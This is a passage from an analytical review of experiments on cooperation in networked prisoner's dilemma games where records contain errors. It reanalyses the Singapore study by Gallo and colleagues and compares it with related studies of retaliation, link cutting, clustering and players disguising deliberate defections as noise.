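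The article's standard errors are unstable. It estimates the reaction of players in slow networks without errors in two regressions, one comparing treatments with and without errors and the other comparing slow and fast link change. The coefficients are almost identical, at 4.65 and 4.63, but the standard errors are 0.58 and 0.33. A common adjustment for small numbers of groups, which uses a t-distribution with 15 degrees of freedom instead of the normal curve, raises the p-value for the weaker reaction from 0.045 to about 0.06 in the slow condition and from 0.014 to about 0.03 in the fast one.

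The article's manuscript also gives the same numbers of observations, 1,985 and 2,335, for both regressions, although they divide the choices differently. Players made 1,920 choices in each treatment over the rounds analysed. From the rates of intended cooperation, we would expect about 1,990 choices by recent cooperators in the slow condition and 2,380 in the fast one, which fits the reported counts. Dividing the same choices by whether there were errors should give about 2,450 without errors and 1,910 with them, so the counts for that regression look like a copying mistake. The mistake probably doesn't affect the coefficients, since they agree closely between the two regressions.

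### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Settling this with more of the same data would take a large sample. If the true factor in the fast condition is 0.54, it would take about 135 networks, or 1,600 players, to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing it from 0.69.

A simpler way is to script the neighbours. The computer could play some positions and show everyone the same sequence of cooperation and defection, while telling some players that the records are exact and others that 15% of them are wrong. Players also could not choose or influence the scripted neighbours, so any difference in reaction would come from what they believed about the records.

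Suri and Watts (2010) already used scripted neighbours in networks without errors, in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*. They recruited people online to play in fixed networks of 24, where everyone had five neighbours and chose how many of 10 points to contribute each round. In 30 of the games, the computer played four positions, contributing either everything or nothing throughout. Human players contributed more beside the generous positions and less beside the selfish ones, so people react to their neighbours, and not only to something that affects the whole network.

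Suri and Watts's results also cast doubt on a linear response. In other games, people with two fully generous neighbours contributed more than people with none, but less than people with one. Suri and Watts suggest that too much generosity invites others to take advantage of it. If the response is nonlinear in this way, errors could cause part of the difference between treatments by changing the mix of neighbours that players see, even if the underlying response is the same across treatments.

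The participants were not told that a computer might be playing. Suri and Watts acknowledge that experimental economists regard such deception as unacceptable in principle. But telling people could weaken the reaction. According to the review *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), when participants knew that some players were artificial but not which ones, cooperative bots raised cooperation slightly among their direct neighbours and had no significant effect on the network as a whole. Telling all participants the same thing would at least keep the comparison between exact and uncertain records fair.

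Varying the error rate would also help, because inference and incentives predict opposite trends. These are the predicted reactions relative to exact records, for scripted neighbours who intend to cooperate either half the time or 90% of the time:

| Error rate | Inference, q = 50% | Inference, q = 90% | What incentives require |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.11 |
| 15% | 0.70 | 0.37 | 1.43 |
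| 25% | 0.50 | 0.21 | 2.00 |

The difference between the two middle columns helps distinguish lower stakes from doubt about intentions as explanations for the weaker reaction. Lower stakes would shrink the reaction by the same factor whether or not neighbours were mostly cooperative, whereas doubt about intentions should weaken it much more among cooperative neighbours.

Some group experiments have used several levels of noise, but in a different form. Salahshour and colleagues had 320 participants and three levels of noise, but only in the size of fines. Van Miltenburg and colleagues describe two group studies in which a contribution had a 10% or 50% chance of appearing as a random amount. Those two studies tested whether people would pay to punish, and a random amount is harder to interpret than a simple reversal.

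Researchers could also ask players, with payment for accuracy, how likely it is that each neighbour meant to defect and what that neighbour will do next. If a seen defection raises players' estimates of intent only 0.69 times as much when errors are possible as when they are not, and their choices respond in proportion, inference explains the weaker reaction. If choices respond less than the estimates do, players have become more tolerant or more erratic. Players' predictions would also show whether they defect on apparent cooperators because they expect to be exploited.

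Showing players each other's intended actions alongside the actual ones, as Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber did with pairs, would remove the need to infer intentions but leave the stakes lower. If doubt about intentions caused the weaker reaction, players in a network would then respond to intended defections as strongly as they do without errors. If lower stakes caused it, their reaction would stay at about 70% of that strength.

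## Do players also stop cutting links with defectors?

In the Singapore experiment, players who faced errors cut fewer links with neighbours who had poor records and more often offered new links to people with poor records. Where links changed fast, the effect was statistically significant. Where they changed slowly, it was mostly in the same direction but could have been due to chance. Retaliation is a weak deterrent in a network even when records are exact, so cooperation depends partly on players' willingness to drop defectors.

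### Why retaliation is weak when players have many neighbours

In the earlier calculation for Ann and her seven neighbours, one round of retaliation was too little to deter a defection. If everyone has k neighbours, she gains 2k points by defecting. With a retaliation strength of r, each neighbour is r/k more likely to defect in the next round, so she loses 8r points in total. Because her gain grows with the number of neighbours and this loss doesn't, her neighbours must keep defecting for at least k/(4r) rounds to deter her.

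Retaliation can also spread. Ann's neighbours see one another defect and respond to that too. Take a cluster in which everyone is linked with everyone else, and suppose Ann goes back to cooperating after one defection. The others defect r more times in total in the next round. Each later round then brings (k − 1)r/k times as many extra defections as the round before, because one of each player's k neighbours is Ann, who has stopped. In a long game, the total is r / (1 − (k − 1)r/k), and Ann's loss exceeds her gain when

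r ≥ k / (k + 3).

With one neighbour, this gives the two-player threshold of 0.25. It rises to 0.70 with seven neighbours and 0.79 with eleven, the number each player had at the start in Singapore. Errors raise every threshold by a factor of 1/0.7. The estimated reactions in this table are average slopes under the earlier assumption that players with exact records defect 10% of the time when no neighbour has defected:

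| | Slow, no errors | Slow, 15% errors | Fast, no errors | Fast, 15% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours assumed | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Strength needed to deter | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Estimated strength | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.44 |

Without errors, retaliation is barely strong enough, and only if it spreads fully. The real networks had gaps, so some of the reaction would have fallen on people with no link to Ann. With errors, retaliation is much too weak even under these favourable assumptions.

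### What a cut link costs

Cutting a link harms only the person on the other end, and having many neighbours doesn't weaken the punishment. Ann gains 2 points on each link where she defects on a cooperator, and loses 3 points a round on each link that a cooperating neighbour cuts.

The speed of link change matters little to this threat. Suppose the computer draws a given pair with probability p each round. After Ann defects, her neighbour has probability p of getting a chance to cut in the next round. If the neighbour cuts and the two link again at their next opportunity, the link is missing for 1/p rounds on average. Ann's expected loss is p × 3 × 1/p, or 3 points, at any speed, because rarer opportunities make a cut less likely but longer-lasting. The threat deters her if the neighbour cuts at least two-thirds of the time when given the chance. With errors at 15%, the required rate is 95%,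 because her neighbour is less likely to see a deliberate defection and the link is worth less to her.

Players were far less strict than that about a single defection. In all four treatments in Singapore, they cut only about 2% of links with neighbours who had cooperated in four or five of the last five rounds, a group that includes those who had defected once. In practice, the threat of losing links applied to people who defected repeatedly.

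### Choosing partners when records are exact

In several experiments that introduced no errors, people cooperated more when they could change partners. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, found that cooperation stayed high when players could update their links frequently, but not when updates were rare. Players cut links with defectors more readily than with cooperators and formed new links with cooperators. Fehl, van der Post and Semmann (2011), in *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation*, also found more cooperation when players could break links, even though they played a separate game with each partner and so could retaliate without harming anyone else. These players mostly broke links with defectors.

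*Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating* (Wang, Suri and Watts, 2012) reports the most informative of these experiments on how players use their links. Groups of 24 people played 12 rounds online and saw up to five past choices of everyone in the group. At set intervals, each player could make a fixed number of changes, either cutting a link or proposing one to a person of their choice. Cooperation stayed between 80% and 100% for most of the game when players could make changes every round or every three rounds, but declined steadily in fixed networks. Allowing one change every three rounds was enough to raise cooperation significantly, and each further increase in the rate of changes added less.

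Only 10% of the changes players made to their links were cuts, so they did little punishing this way. Cooperators accepted about 40% of the proposals they received from defectors and rarely cut those links afterwards. The payoffs partly explain this. A cooperator earned 4 points from a link with another cooperator and lost 1 from a link with a defector, so a cooperator with one change to make gained more by adding a cooperator than by dropping a defector. But some groups were almost fully linked by the fourth round, with few or no players left to add, and cooperators there still responded to defectors by defecting instead of cutting links, after which defection spread through the group.

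Wang and colleagues then made links with defectors more harmful, so that a cooperator lost 5 points to a defector and two defectors lost 1 point each. The share of cuts rose to 22%, and in seven of the nine games with changing links, cooperation was above 90% in at least nine of the 12 rounds. However, the players were experienced, because the same 108 people filled all the places in 94 games, or about 21 games each.

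The Singapore payoffs meet both of the conditions that made players cut links in that experiment. A cooperator loses more from a link with a defector (5 points) than it gains from a new link with a cooperator (3), and two linked defectors both lose points. Yet individual cooperation without errors was only 60% to 68%. One likely reason is that the computer drew the pairs, so Singapore players could not choose which links to reconsider. They also started with all 66 links in place, so cooperators had to cut existing links to get away from defectors. Wang and colleagues' players started with five neighbours each and could add links selectively.

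*Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* (2013) reports a "Goldilocks" effect among 1,529 people in 90 networks, with cooperation highest when links changed at an intermediate speed. When links changed too slowly, players kept many of them, including links with defectors. When links changed too fast, defectors reconnected faster than cooperators could drop them, and players went back to retaliating.

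### Does partner choice need records?

Changing partners should help most when players know whom to avoid. Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2015), in *Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups*, tested this with 243 people in groups of 17 to 25. Players saw zero, one, three or five past actions of everyone in the group. Those who saw none knew how many neighbours had cooperated but not which ones. Cooperation lasted only when players had records, and links between cooperators lasted longer when records were longer. Links with defectors cost nothing in this game, so players had no financial reason to cut them.

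Cuesta and colleagues also found that a weighted average of a player's most recent action and their share of cooperative past actions described well how others judged their record. That rule works with exact records, but if players didn't adjust for errors, a single error in the last round would do a lot of damage to a player's reputation.

Gallo and Yan (2015), in *The Effects of Reputational and Social Knowledge on Cooperation*, separated the effect of knowing people's past actions from that of knowing who is linked with whom. They had 364 people play in groups of 13. In the basic treatment, players saw only their own neighbours' past actions. Other treatments added everyone's past actions, a map of the whole network, or both. According to PsyPost's *Cooperative communities emerge in transparent social networks* (2015), showing everyone's actions almost doubled cooperation, while the map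 alone had little effect. Yan (2014), in *A Computational Game-Theoretic Study of Reputation*, compares seven groups per treatment and reports p = 0.047 for adding everyone's past actions and p = 0.013 for adding both.

When players had both everyone's records and a map of the network, the most cooperative people formed their own community, cut links with outsiders and refused their offers to reconnect. An interaction inside this community was worth 23% more than one in the less cooperative community. Singapore players saw everyone's records but had no map, so they lacked some of the information that helped cooperators separate in that experiment.

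Other evidence suggests that records matter less. *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* reports an experiment with 2,675 people in which records affected whom players chose as partners, but the level of cooperation depended only on whether links could change. Tsvetkova (2021), in *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games*, explains that partner choice alone can make nearly everyone cooperate, so records can add little. Tsvetkova finds the evidence that records bring cooperators more partners more convincing than the evidence that records make cooperators cluster together.

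Records may also do little when players can't leave. Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, put 156 people in groups of six. In each of 40 rounds, a player met two of the other five and could treat each differently. In some groups, players saw only their own results, and in others they saw everyone's. In theory, information about third parties should help because the whole group can punish a defector. Under trigger strategies, cooperation can last if the chance of continuing is at least 1/2 when players see everyone's results, or at least 5/7 when they see only their own.

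Cooperation was no higher in the informed groups. Corten and colleagues suggest that random noise in people's choices or simple learning from experience could explain this. Each pair also met about 16 times, so players soon knew their partners first-hand, and a player who learned that someone had cheated a third person could respond only by defecting. The result is compatible with the partner-choice experiments and suggests that a public record helps only when people can use it, for example to choose partners.

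### Cuts and offers when records contain errors

Gallo and colleagues sorted players' decisions to cut or offer links by the other person's last five actual actions. A poor record has at most one cooperation, a mixed record has two or three, and a good record has four or five. They call a player lenient for keeping a link with someone who has a poor record, and forgiving for offering such a person a link. In two-player games, leniency and forgiveness instead describe decisions about whether to defect.

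Players offered links to about 90% of people with good records in every treatment, and to fewer than 58% of the others. Errors made them less selective. This table shows the odds of cutting or offering a link with errors, divided by the odds without them. The 95% ranges come from the reported standard errors:

| | Slow link change | Fast link change |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting a link, poor record | 0.67 (0.31 to 1.5) | 0.39 (0.19 to 0.81) |
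| Cutting a link, mixed record | 0.69 (0.37 to 1.3) | 0.44 (0.29 to 0.66) |
| Offering a link, poor record | 5.4 (0.2 to 170) | 2.2 (1.02 to 4.8) |
| Offering a link, mixed record | 1.2 (0.6 to 2.3) | 2.1 (1.4 to 3.2) |

In the fast condition, all four effects are significant. Suppose, for illustration, that a neighbour with exact records cuts a link to a defector with a poor record 40% of the time when the chance arises. The chance comes every other round, so the link would last five rounds on average. With errors in the records, the neighbour would cut 21% of the time and the link would last almost ten rounds.

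Gallo and colleagues conclude that errors affect link punishment only when links change fast. They reason that a player who keeps a bad neighbour in the fast condition can reconsider two rounds later, but in the slow condition the next chance is 11 rounds away on average, so generosity is too risky.

The data don't show that the two conditions differ. For cutting links with poor-record neighbours, the coefficients behind the table are −0.40 in the slow condition and −0.95 in the fast one, with standard errors of 0.39 and 0.38. The difference is 0.55 (standard error 0.54, p ≈ 0.31). For mixed records, the p-value for the difference is about 0.24. For offers to people with poor records, the slow estimate is larger but too imprecise to be of much use. Players had far fewer chances to change links in the slow condition (508 chances to cut a poor-record link, against 1,009), so an effect there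 was harder to detect.

If we assume the effect on cutting poor-record links is the same at both speeds and average the two estimates by their precision, errors halve the odds of a cut (95% range for the odds ratio, 0.30 to 0.86). Errors probably made players more lenient about links, but nobody knows whether speed changes this effect. The 2020 version of the study by Gallo and colleagues instead reported that errors led to more offers to people with poor records at both speeds, and explained why players in slow networks might forgive strangers while punishing neighbours.

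Another part of their argument, that players lose little by waiting when another chance will come soon, has better support. For partners with the same poor record, the odds of cutting a link were about a third as high in the fast condition as in the slow one when there were no errors, and a quarter as high when there were. Selection may explain some of this difference. Strict players in fast networks would already have cut their worst links, so the bad links left in the data would belong to more tolerant players.

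Players in the fast condition were also quicker to drop links that the other person had proposed. When a neighbour had a mixed record, the odds of cutting the link were about 50% higher if the player had first declined to propose it and then accepted the neighbour's offer. Leniency therefore depends partly on how a relationship began, an effect that can't arise in experiments that assign partners.

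### Were players giving defectors the benefit of the doubt?

The explanation that Gallo and colleagues give for leniency is that a poor record might belong to an unlucky cooperator. We can check how often that would happen. The table shows how likely three kinds of player are to have each record when the computer reverses 15% of choices:

| Cooperations in last five rounds | Always intends to cooperate | Chooses at random | Always intends to defect |
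|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 (poor) | 0.2% | 19% | 84% |
| 2 or 3 (mixed) | 16% | 63% | 16% |
| 4 or 5 (good) | 84% | 19% | 0.2% |

A steady defector is about 375 times as likely as a steady cooperator to have a poor record. Suppose Ann believes at first that 99 in 100 players are steady cooperators and 1 in 100 is a steady defector. After seeing a player's poor record, she should still think it 79% likely that the player is a steady defector. Doubt about which of these two types a player is can't explain why players kept links with people who had poor records.

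A mixed record, by contrast, is equally likely from a steady cooperator and a steady defector, so Ann can't use it to tell which one she faces. With exact records, neither would ever have one. If doubt about accidents caused the leniency, errors should have changed how players treated mixed records much more than how they treated poor ones. But in the fast condition, errors cut the odds of dropping a neighbour by similar amounts, to 0.44 of their former level for mixed records and 0.39 for poor ones.

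Few people are so consistent, and players might have suspected that a poor record belonged to an inconsistent player and not a committed defector. Someone who chooses at random has a poor record 19% of the time. But a cooperator would still lose points on average by keeping a link with a random chooser. A cooperator earns 3 points when the neighbour cooperates and loses 5 when the neighbour defects, so the link yields a gain only if the neighbour cooperates more than 62.5% of the time. For a player who plans to defect, the threshold is 37.5%, so a link with a random chooser yields a gain. Errors shrink these gains and losses but don't change either threshold. Some of the extra leniency might therefore come from players who meant to defect, since there were more of them when there were errors. The regressions adjust for the player's last intended action, but not for what the player planned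 to do next.

A poor record might also belong to a basically cooperative player who was retaliating, perhaps for other players' accidental defections. That possibility raises doubt about the player's motive, not about whether the defections were deliberate. It could justify keeping the link if a neighbor expected the player to return to cooperation soon.

Lower stakes are another possible explanation. A cooperator linked to a steady defector loses 5 points a round without errors but 3.5 with them, so cutting the link saves 30% less.

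The simplest explanation for the similar treatment of poor and mixed records is that players discounted all bad records by a similar amount. Knowing that 15% of actions were wrong, they may have become less harsh overall without working out that accidents could plausibly explain two defections in five actions but almost never five in five. Players who judge a record by its average and its last action, as Cuesta and colleagues found, would not naturally see how quickly the evidence adds up. No one has asked players what they inferred from these records, so this remains a guess.

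### Clusters of cooperators

If cooperators can't tell whom to drop, they should find it harder to group together. Gallo and colleagues tested this by classifying players by their first choice in the game, before anyone had seen anyone else's behaviour. They then compared the share of first-round cooperators' links that went to other first-round cooperators (H) with the share of such players in the network (w), using the index

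(H − w) / (1 − w).

The clustering index is 1 if first-round cooperators link only with one another. In the fast condition, errors lowered it significantly, from 0.122 to −0.006 (p = 0.046). In the slow condition, it fell from 0.061 to −0.024, but the drop was not significant. Gallo and colleagues treat zero as no clustering, and by that standard clustering disappeared.

In a network of 12, however, the benchmark for no clustering is −1/11, or about −0.09, rather than zero, because players can't link with themselves. In a fully linked network, where nobody has chosen their neighbours, a first-round cooperator's 11 neighbours include one cooperator fewer than the network does, so the index is −1/11 whatever the number of cooperators. Measured from this benchmark, clustering fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in the fast condition and from 0.15 to 0.07 in the slow one. Errors removed more than half of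 the clustering, but not all, in both conditions, and the proportional drop was nearly the same. Wang and colleagues avoided the benchmark problem by comparing each network with what they would expect if the players' positions were shuffled at random.

First-round choices also roughly indicate how cooperative a player is. In the fast condition, first-round cooperators intended to cooperate 77% of the time without errors and 67% with them, compared with 56% and 42% for first-round defectors. The gap between the groups was no smaller with errors, so the drop in clustering doesn't come from the groups becoming more alike. But errors shrink the gap that other players can see by 30%, which would make it harder to sort people by their records even if everyone were as strict as they are without errors.

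### Do players swap one punishment for the other?

Gallo and colleagues found that retaliation was weaker when links changed fast. Without errors, the coefficient on the share of neighbours seen defecting fell from 4.63 in slow networks to 3.67 in fast ones, a drop significant only at the 10% level. With errors, it fell from 3.18 to 1.97, which is significant at the 5% level. In their interpretation, players in slow networks rely on retaliation because they seldom get to cut links, while players in fast networks partly replace it with cutting links, which is a more precise punishment.

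Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, give a reason not to expect full substitution. In their changing networks, players' switches to cooperation did not depend on how their neighbours behaved. They suggest that a player surrounded by defectors may still want to cooperate to attract better partners. But defection still spread between neighbours, and they propose that this is because cooperators are willing to retaliate even when this lowers their own payoff. Singapore players in fast networks also kept retaliating, though less strongly than those in slow ones.

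The Singapore design would allow a direct test of whether players cut links instead of retaliating. The computer drew pairs at random, so some players had the chance to cut a link with a defecting neighbour just before choosing an action, and others in the same position did not. If cutting links replaces retaliation, players who had the chance should retaliate less than those who didn't. Gallo and colleagues do not report this comparison.

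When errors appeared in the fast condition, players took longer to cut links with defectors who had poor records, and they also retaliated less against defectors they stayed linked to. They therefore did not use one punishment to make up for the other.

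## Do players hide deliberate defections behind the noise?

In Singapore, players with good records chose to defect about twice as often when there were errors as when there were none. Most of this rise is what we would expect if everyone had cooperated less, whatever their record. Gallo and colleagues take the rise as a sign that people used the errors as cover, and some people do use chance this way in other experiments.

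### How hiding would work

Suppose Ann has seven neighbours, has cooperated for five rounds and now chooses to defect once. She gains 1.4 points from each neighbour on average, or about 10 in all. Her neighbours will probably see the defection, but as far as they know, it could easily be an accident. If they don't retaliate, she can do it again once it has dropped off her five-round record.

If Ann defects in every fifth round, her record shows four or five cooperations 58% of the time, two or three 41%, and one or none 1%. For someone who always means to cooperate, the figures are 84%, 16% and 0.2%. Five rounds are therefore too few to tell the two apart reliably. If records were exact, hers would always show one defection in five, and everyone would know it was deliberate.

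Noise hides deliberate defections less well as they become more common. If players with good records choose to defect 5% of the time, only 23% of the defections that others see from them are deliberate, but that share rises to 71% if they choose to defect 30% of the time.

### Opportunistic play in Singapore

Gallo and colleagues define opportunistic play as choosing to defect after actually cooperating in at least four of the last five rounds. They measured it over rounds 6 to 21 because a full record takes five rounds to build. With slow link change, players with such records chose to defect 14% of the time without errors and 33% with them (p = 0.009). With fast link change, the rate was 16% without errors and 30% with them (p = 0.021). The result also holds for players who had cooperated in exactly four of the last five rounds.

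Errors affect this measure even if nobody changes their behaviour, because they change who has a good record. In a hypothetical group, half the players choose to cooperate 95% of the time and the other half 40%, whatever happens. Without errors, 98% of the first half and 9% of the second half have a good record at any moment, and players with good records choose to defect 9.5% of the time. With errors at 15%, accidents spoil the records of many reliable players and improve those of a few unreliable ones, so the shares become 77% and 11%, and players with good records choose to defect 12% of the time. This rise of 2.5 points is much smaller than the real rises of 19 and 14 points.

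Selection alone therefore explains little. The overall drop in cooperation matters much more. To estimate its effect, we can start with hypothetical groups that match the treatments without errors. In the slow condition, a group in which half the players cooperate 88% of the time and half 32% reproduces both the average cooperation rate (60%) and the 14% rate of opportunistic play. In the fast condition, rates of 90% and 46% reproduce the corresponding figures. We can then add errors, and then lower everyone's cooperation by the average drop in the experiment, which was 16 points in the slow condition and 12 in the fast one.

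| Defection by players with good records | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Observed without errors | 14% | 16% |
| Imaginary group with errors, same behaviour | 17% | 18% |
| Imaginary group with errors, everyone cooperates less | 30% | 28% |
| Observed with errors | 33% | 30% |

A general drop in cooperation gives rates within two or three percentage points of those observed, a gap too small to be meaningful with eight networks per treatment. The exercise can't rule out hiding, because its imaginary players choose at random and ignore their neighbours. It does show that the measure would have roughly doubled even if nobody had hidden deliberate defections.

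Errors reduced cooperation more among players who had defected in the first round than among those who had cooperated. If hiding were the main cause, the drop should have been largest among players who usually had good records to hide behind. In the slow condition, first-round cooperators cooperated 69% of the time without errors and 54% with them, while first-round defectors went from 48% to 30%. In the fast condition, cooperation fell by 10 points among first-round cooperators and 14 among first-round defectors.

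The noise also did little to hide deliberate defections. From the rates of opportunistic play, we can work out that 74% of the defections that others saw from players with good records were deliberate in the slow condition, and 71% in the fast one. A typical defection was even more likely to be deliberate.

### Other reasons to defect with a good record

A player with a good record might defect because neighbours react less strongly to defection in general. Gallo and colleagues treat this weaker deterrence as a separate cause of the fall in cooperation, but it is easy to confuse with hiding. A player who is hiding expects neighbours to excuse the defection because the rest of the record looks honest, whereas a player responding to weaker deterrence expects a mild reaction whatever the record looks like. Weaker deterrence should therefore make players with poor records defect more as well.

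Some players who seem opportunistic may be cooperators who gave up. Opportunistic play is defined only by a player's own record, not by what the neighbours have been doing. If Ann cooperates for five rounds while most of her neighbours defect, and then defects herself, she counts as an opportunist even though she is retaliating. She also counts as one if she defects first because she expects them to defect. Errors gave cooperators more reason to give up. Judging by the numbers of links of each kind, players who meant to cooperate in the slow condition saw about 38% of their neighbours defect when there were no errors and 51% when there were. In the fast condition, the shares were 29% and 45%.

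The computer's random reversals make it possible to distinguish these motives. Suppose two players chose to cooperate in each of the last five rounds, and the computer reversed one of the second player's choices but none of the first's. If the first player now defects, their record will still show four cooperations out of five, while the second player's would probably drop to three. If players manage their records, the first should be more likely to defect. Weaker deterrence and discouragement would not produce this difference if both players have seen the same behaviour from their neighbours. Gallo and colleagues report only the averages, not this comparison.

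### False cooperators in pairs

In the Harvard games, some participants wrote in the questionnaire that they had cooperated at first and then defected, hoping their partner would mistake the defections for errors. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore added a "false cooperator" to their list of strategies, a player who cooperates in the first round and defects in every later one.

Almost nobody seems to have played the false cooperator strategy. Its estimated share was between 0 and 1% in the four treatments with an error rate of one in eight. It was 2% with an error rate of one in sixteen, and also 2% in the treatment without errors, where players couldn't pass off defections as errors. None of these shares differs significantly from zero. The method can miss strategies that fewer than 5% of players use, so a few false cooperators may have gone undetected, but they can't have been common.

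This is weaker evidence about occasional hiding, because no strategy on the list cooperates most of the time and defects now and then under cover of the noise. The estimation method would treat such defections as players' own slips. Slips were more common when players couldn't see each other's intentions. Rand and colleagues estimate that players slipped in 9% of choices in games with a gift of 8 and hidden intentions, compared with 5% in games without errors. With a gift of 3, the rates were 10% and 6%. Some of the extra slips could be disguised defections, but a slip can also be an unexpected act of cooperation, and people probably slip more when they have more to work out.

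Other participants wrote that they had defected first and cooperated afterwards to take advantage of lenient partners. Fudenberg and colleagues simulated strategies against the estimated mix of opponents and found that the best strategy that opens with defection earned slightly more than the best cooperative one whenever the gift was 4 points or more. The cooperative strategy earned 5.3% less with a gift of 4, 0.9% less with a gift of 5 and 0.2% less with a gift of 8. Yet players hardly used the strategies that would have earned the most. The researchers suggest that exploiting others in this way doesn't fit people's intuitions about how to cooperate, and that the gain was too small for players to discover in a single session.

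Tit-for-two-tats, a common strategy in these games, can be exploited by alternating between defection and cooperation. It retaliates only after two defections in a row, which an alternating player produces only by accident. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that, for every gift size they tried, alternating earns more against tit-for-two-tats than tit-for-two-tats earns against itself. They estimate that at most 1% of players alternated, even though the noise could have made their deliberate defections look like accidents.

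### When partners can see what was intended

The nearest thing to a direct test is the experiment in which Rand and colleagues showed players their partner's intended actions, so that nobody could pass off a deliberate defection as an accident. The games followed the earlier Harvard design, with a gift of either 3 or 8 points. The comparison covers 338 people in three conditions, and these results come from each session's last four games:

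| | No errors | Errors, intentions visible | Errors, intentions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gift of 3** | | | |
| Cooperation, all rounds | 49% | 60% | 32% |
| Cooperation, opening round | 73% | 75% | 54% |
| Estimated share who always defect | 18% | 18% | 29% |
| **Gift of 8** | | | |
| Cooperation, all rounds | 78% | 75% | 59% |
| Cooperation, opening round | 83% | 86% | 76% |
| Estimated share who always defect | 7% | 10% | 23% |

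Making intentions visible raised cooperation by 28 percentage points with the small gift and 16 with the large one, both statistically significant increases. When the computer had reversed the partner's choice, 82% of replies matched the intention rather than the outcome. Players who could see intentions treated failed defections much like successful ones. With the gift of 8, they cooperated after 36% of attempted defections that the computer had turned into cooperation and after 28% of those that went through, a difference that could be due to chance.

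This fits the idea that people hide deliberate defections when they can, but the treatment changes two things at once. Ben can see when Ann defects deliberately, and Ann can see what Ben intended, so she no longer has to wonder whether he is exploiting her. Either change could raise cooperation.

Weaker deterrence seems to have mattered more than hiding, judging by the players who always defected. These players never build a good record, so they can't easily pass for unlucky cooperators, yet always defecting was 11 to 13 percentage points more common when intentions were hidden. It also did better relative to other strategies. With the gift of 8, always defecting earned about 9 points a game less than the best strategy when intentions were hidden, and about 19 less when they were visible. With the gift of 3, it was the best strategy when intentions were hidden and one of the worst when they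 were visible. The gap in the opening round, which is 21 percentage points with the gift of 3, also arises before anyone has a record to hide behind, although a player who defects at once can still hope that the partner blames the computer.

The comparison also has a weakness, because the sessions with hidden intentions, and those without errors for the gift of 8, came from the earlier Harvard experiment, which matched players with partners differently from the newer sessions. Rand and colleagues cite evidence that the matching rule makes no difference to cooperation. A more precise test would reveal only one player's intentions. That player could not pass off a deliberate defection as an error, but still would not know whether the partner's defections were deliberate. The partner could still disguise defections as errors, but would know the first player's intentions.

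In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) let participants in a repeated game with errors tell each other which action they intended. Players couldn't prove their intentions, so they could lie, most obviously to make a deliberate defection look like an accident. Most messages were honest, but most participants lied at least occasionally. Being able to send messages raised cooperation when cooperation paid well and lowered it when it paid less.

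### Blaming chance when nobody can retaliate

The clearest evidence that people use chance as cover comes from outside repeated games. Andreoni and Bernheim paired 118 students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison for a dictator game, in which one person, the dictator, decides how to divide $20 with a partner who has no say. At the end, everyone in the room learned who the dictators were and how much each partner had received.

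The researchers then gave dictators an excuse for giving little. With a probability of 0, 25%, 50% or 75%, chance would override the dictator's decision and give the partner either a very small amount ($0 in one version, $1 in the other) or almost everything, with equal odds. Dictators chose only after learning that their choice would count, so the probability affected only what others could conclude from the outcome.

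In the $1 version, 69% of dictators split the money equally and 3% gave $1 when there was no chance of an override. When the probability of an override was 75%, 34% split it equally and 48% gave $1. In the $0 version, 57% split it equally and 30% kept everything when there was no chance of an override. As the probability rose, equal splits became rarer and more dictators kept everything.

The choice of $1 makes this convincing. A dictator who cared only about money would have kept all $20, as 17% did in the $1 version when there was no excuse. With a 75% chance of an override, that share fell to 10%, because giving nothing could only have been the dictator's own choice. In the $0 version, nobody gave exactly $1 at any probability. People gave up a dollar to match what chance might have done. Neither general discouragement nor weaker deterrence would produce this pattern, and the game had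 no deterrence to weaken. Still, a third of dictators split the money equally even when they had an excellent excuse.

A player who passes off a deliberate defection as an accident can't expect better treatment than people give to real accidents, which they don't always excuse. Rand and colleagues summarise one-shot games run by Gary Charness and David Levine, in which luck could spoil a well-meant choice. Participants knew their partner's intention. When it was good, 59% rewarded the partner if the outcome was also good, but only 28% did if the outcome was bad.

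The wording of the instructions may also matter. Rand and colleagues asked 96 people online to rate, from 1 to 7, how intentional a defection was when the player had chosen to cooperate. Some read that the computer made errors, and others read that each choice was a lottery with the same odds. The first group rated the defection 2.27 on average, and the second rated it 3.33. The Singapore instructions told players that their intended action "may or may not be implemented correctly", which is closer to the first wording, the one that made the defection seem less intentional.

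However, the Singapore players had less reason to hide defections than the dictators in Wisconsin. They knew each other only by random ID, so nobody in the room could connect a defection to a person. Hiding a defection could protect them only from retaliation and from losing links, and neighbours rarely cut links with players who had four or five cooperations on their record, whether or not the records were exact.

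## Does it matter whether a record is wrong by chance or falsified?

Singapore players could hope that others would mistake a deliberate defection for an accident, but they couldn't change what their records showed, whereas players in other experiments could. People have reason to doubt bad records when errors happen by chance and good records when players can falsify them, and either doubt can weaken their response to what they see. The effect on cooperation is less consistent, with falsification barely changing it in one network experiment and destroying it in another.

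### Buying a better record

Antonioni and colleagues' experiment involved 140 students in Lausanne, in groups of 20. Each player started with four neighbours and had to choose the same action towards all of them. Two linked cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and all other outcomes gave 0. The game lasted 30 rounds, though players knew only that it would last between 20 and 50. In each round they could cut a link and offer a new one to a random player. They saw how many times someone had cooperated in the last five rounds, but not in what order, and they couldn't recognise a neighbour from one round to the next.

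Three groups played with accurate records. In the other four, players could pay 4 points to add one cooperation to their displayed count for one round. A player who had cooperated twice could pay 8 points to show a count of four. Everyone knew that others could do this, but not who had done it.

Overall cooperation hardly differed between the two versions. About 60% of players cooperated at the start and about 50% at the end, and the final true counts did not differ significantly (p = 0.34). With only seven groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate drop in cooperation, but not a collapse.

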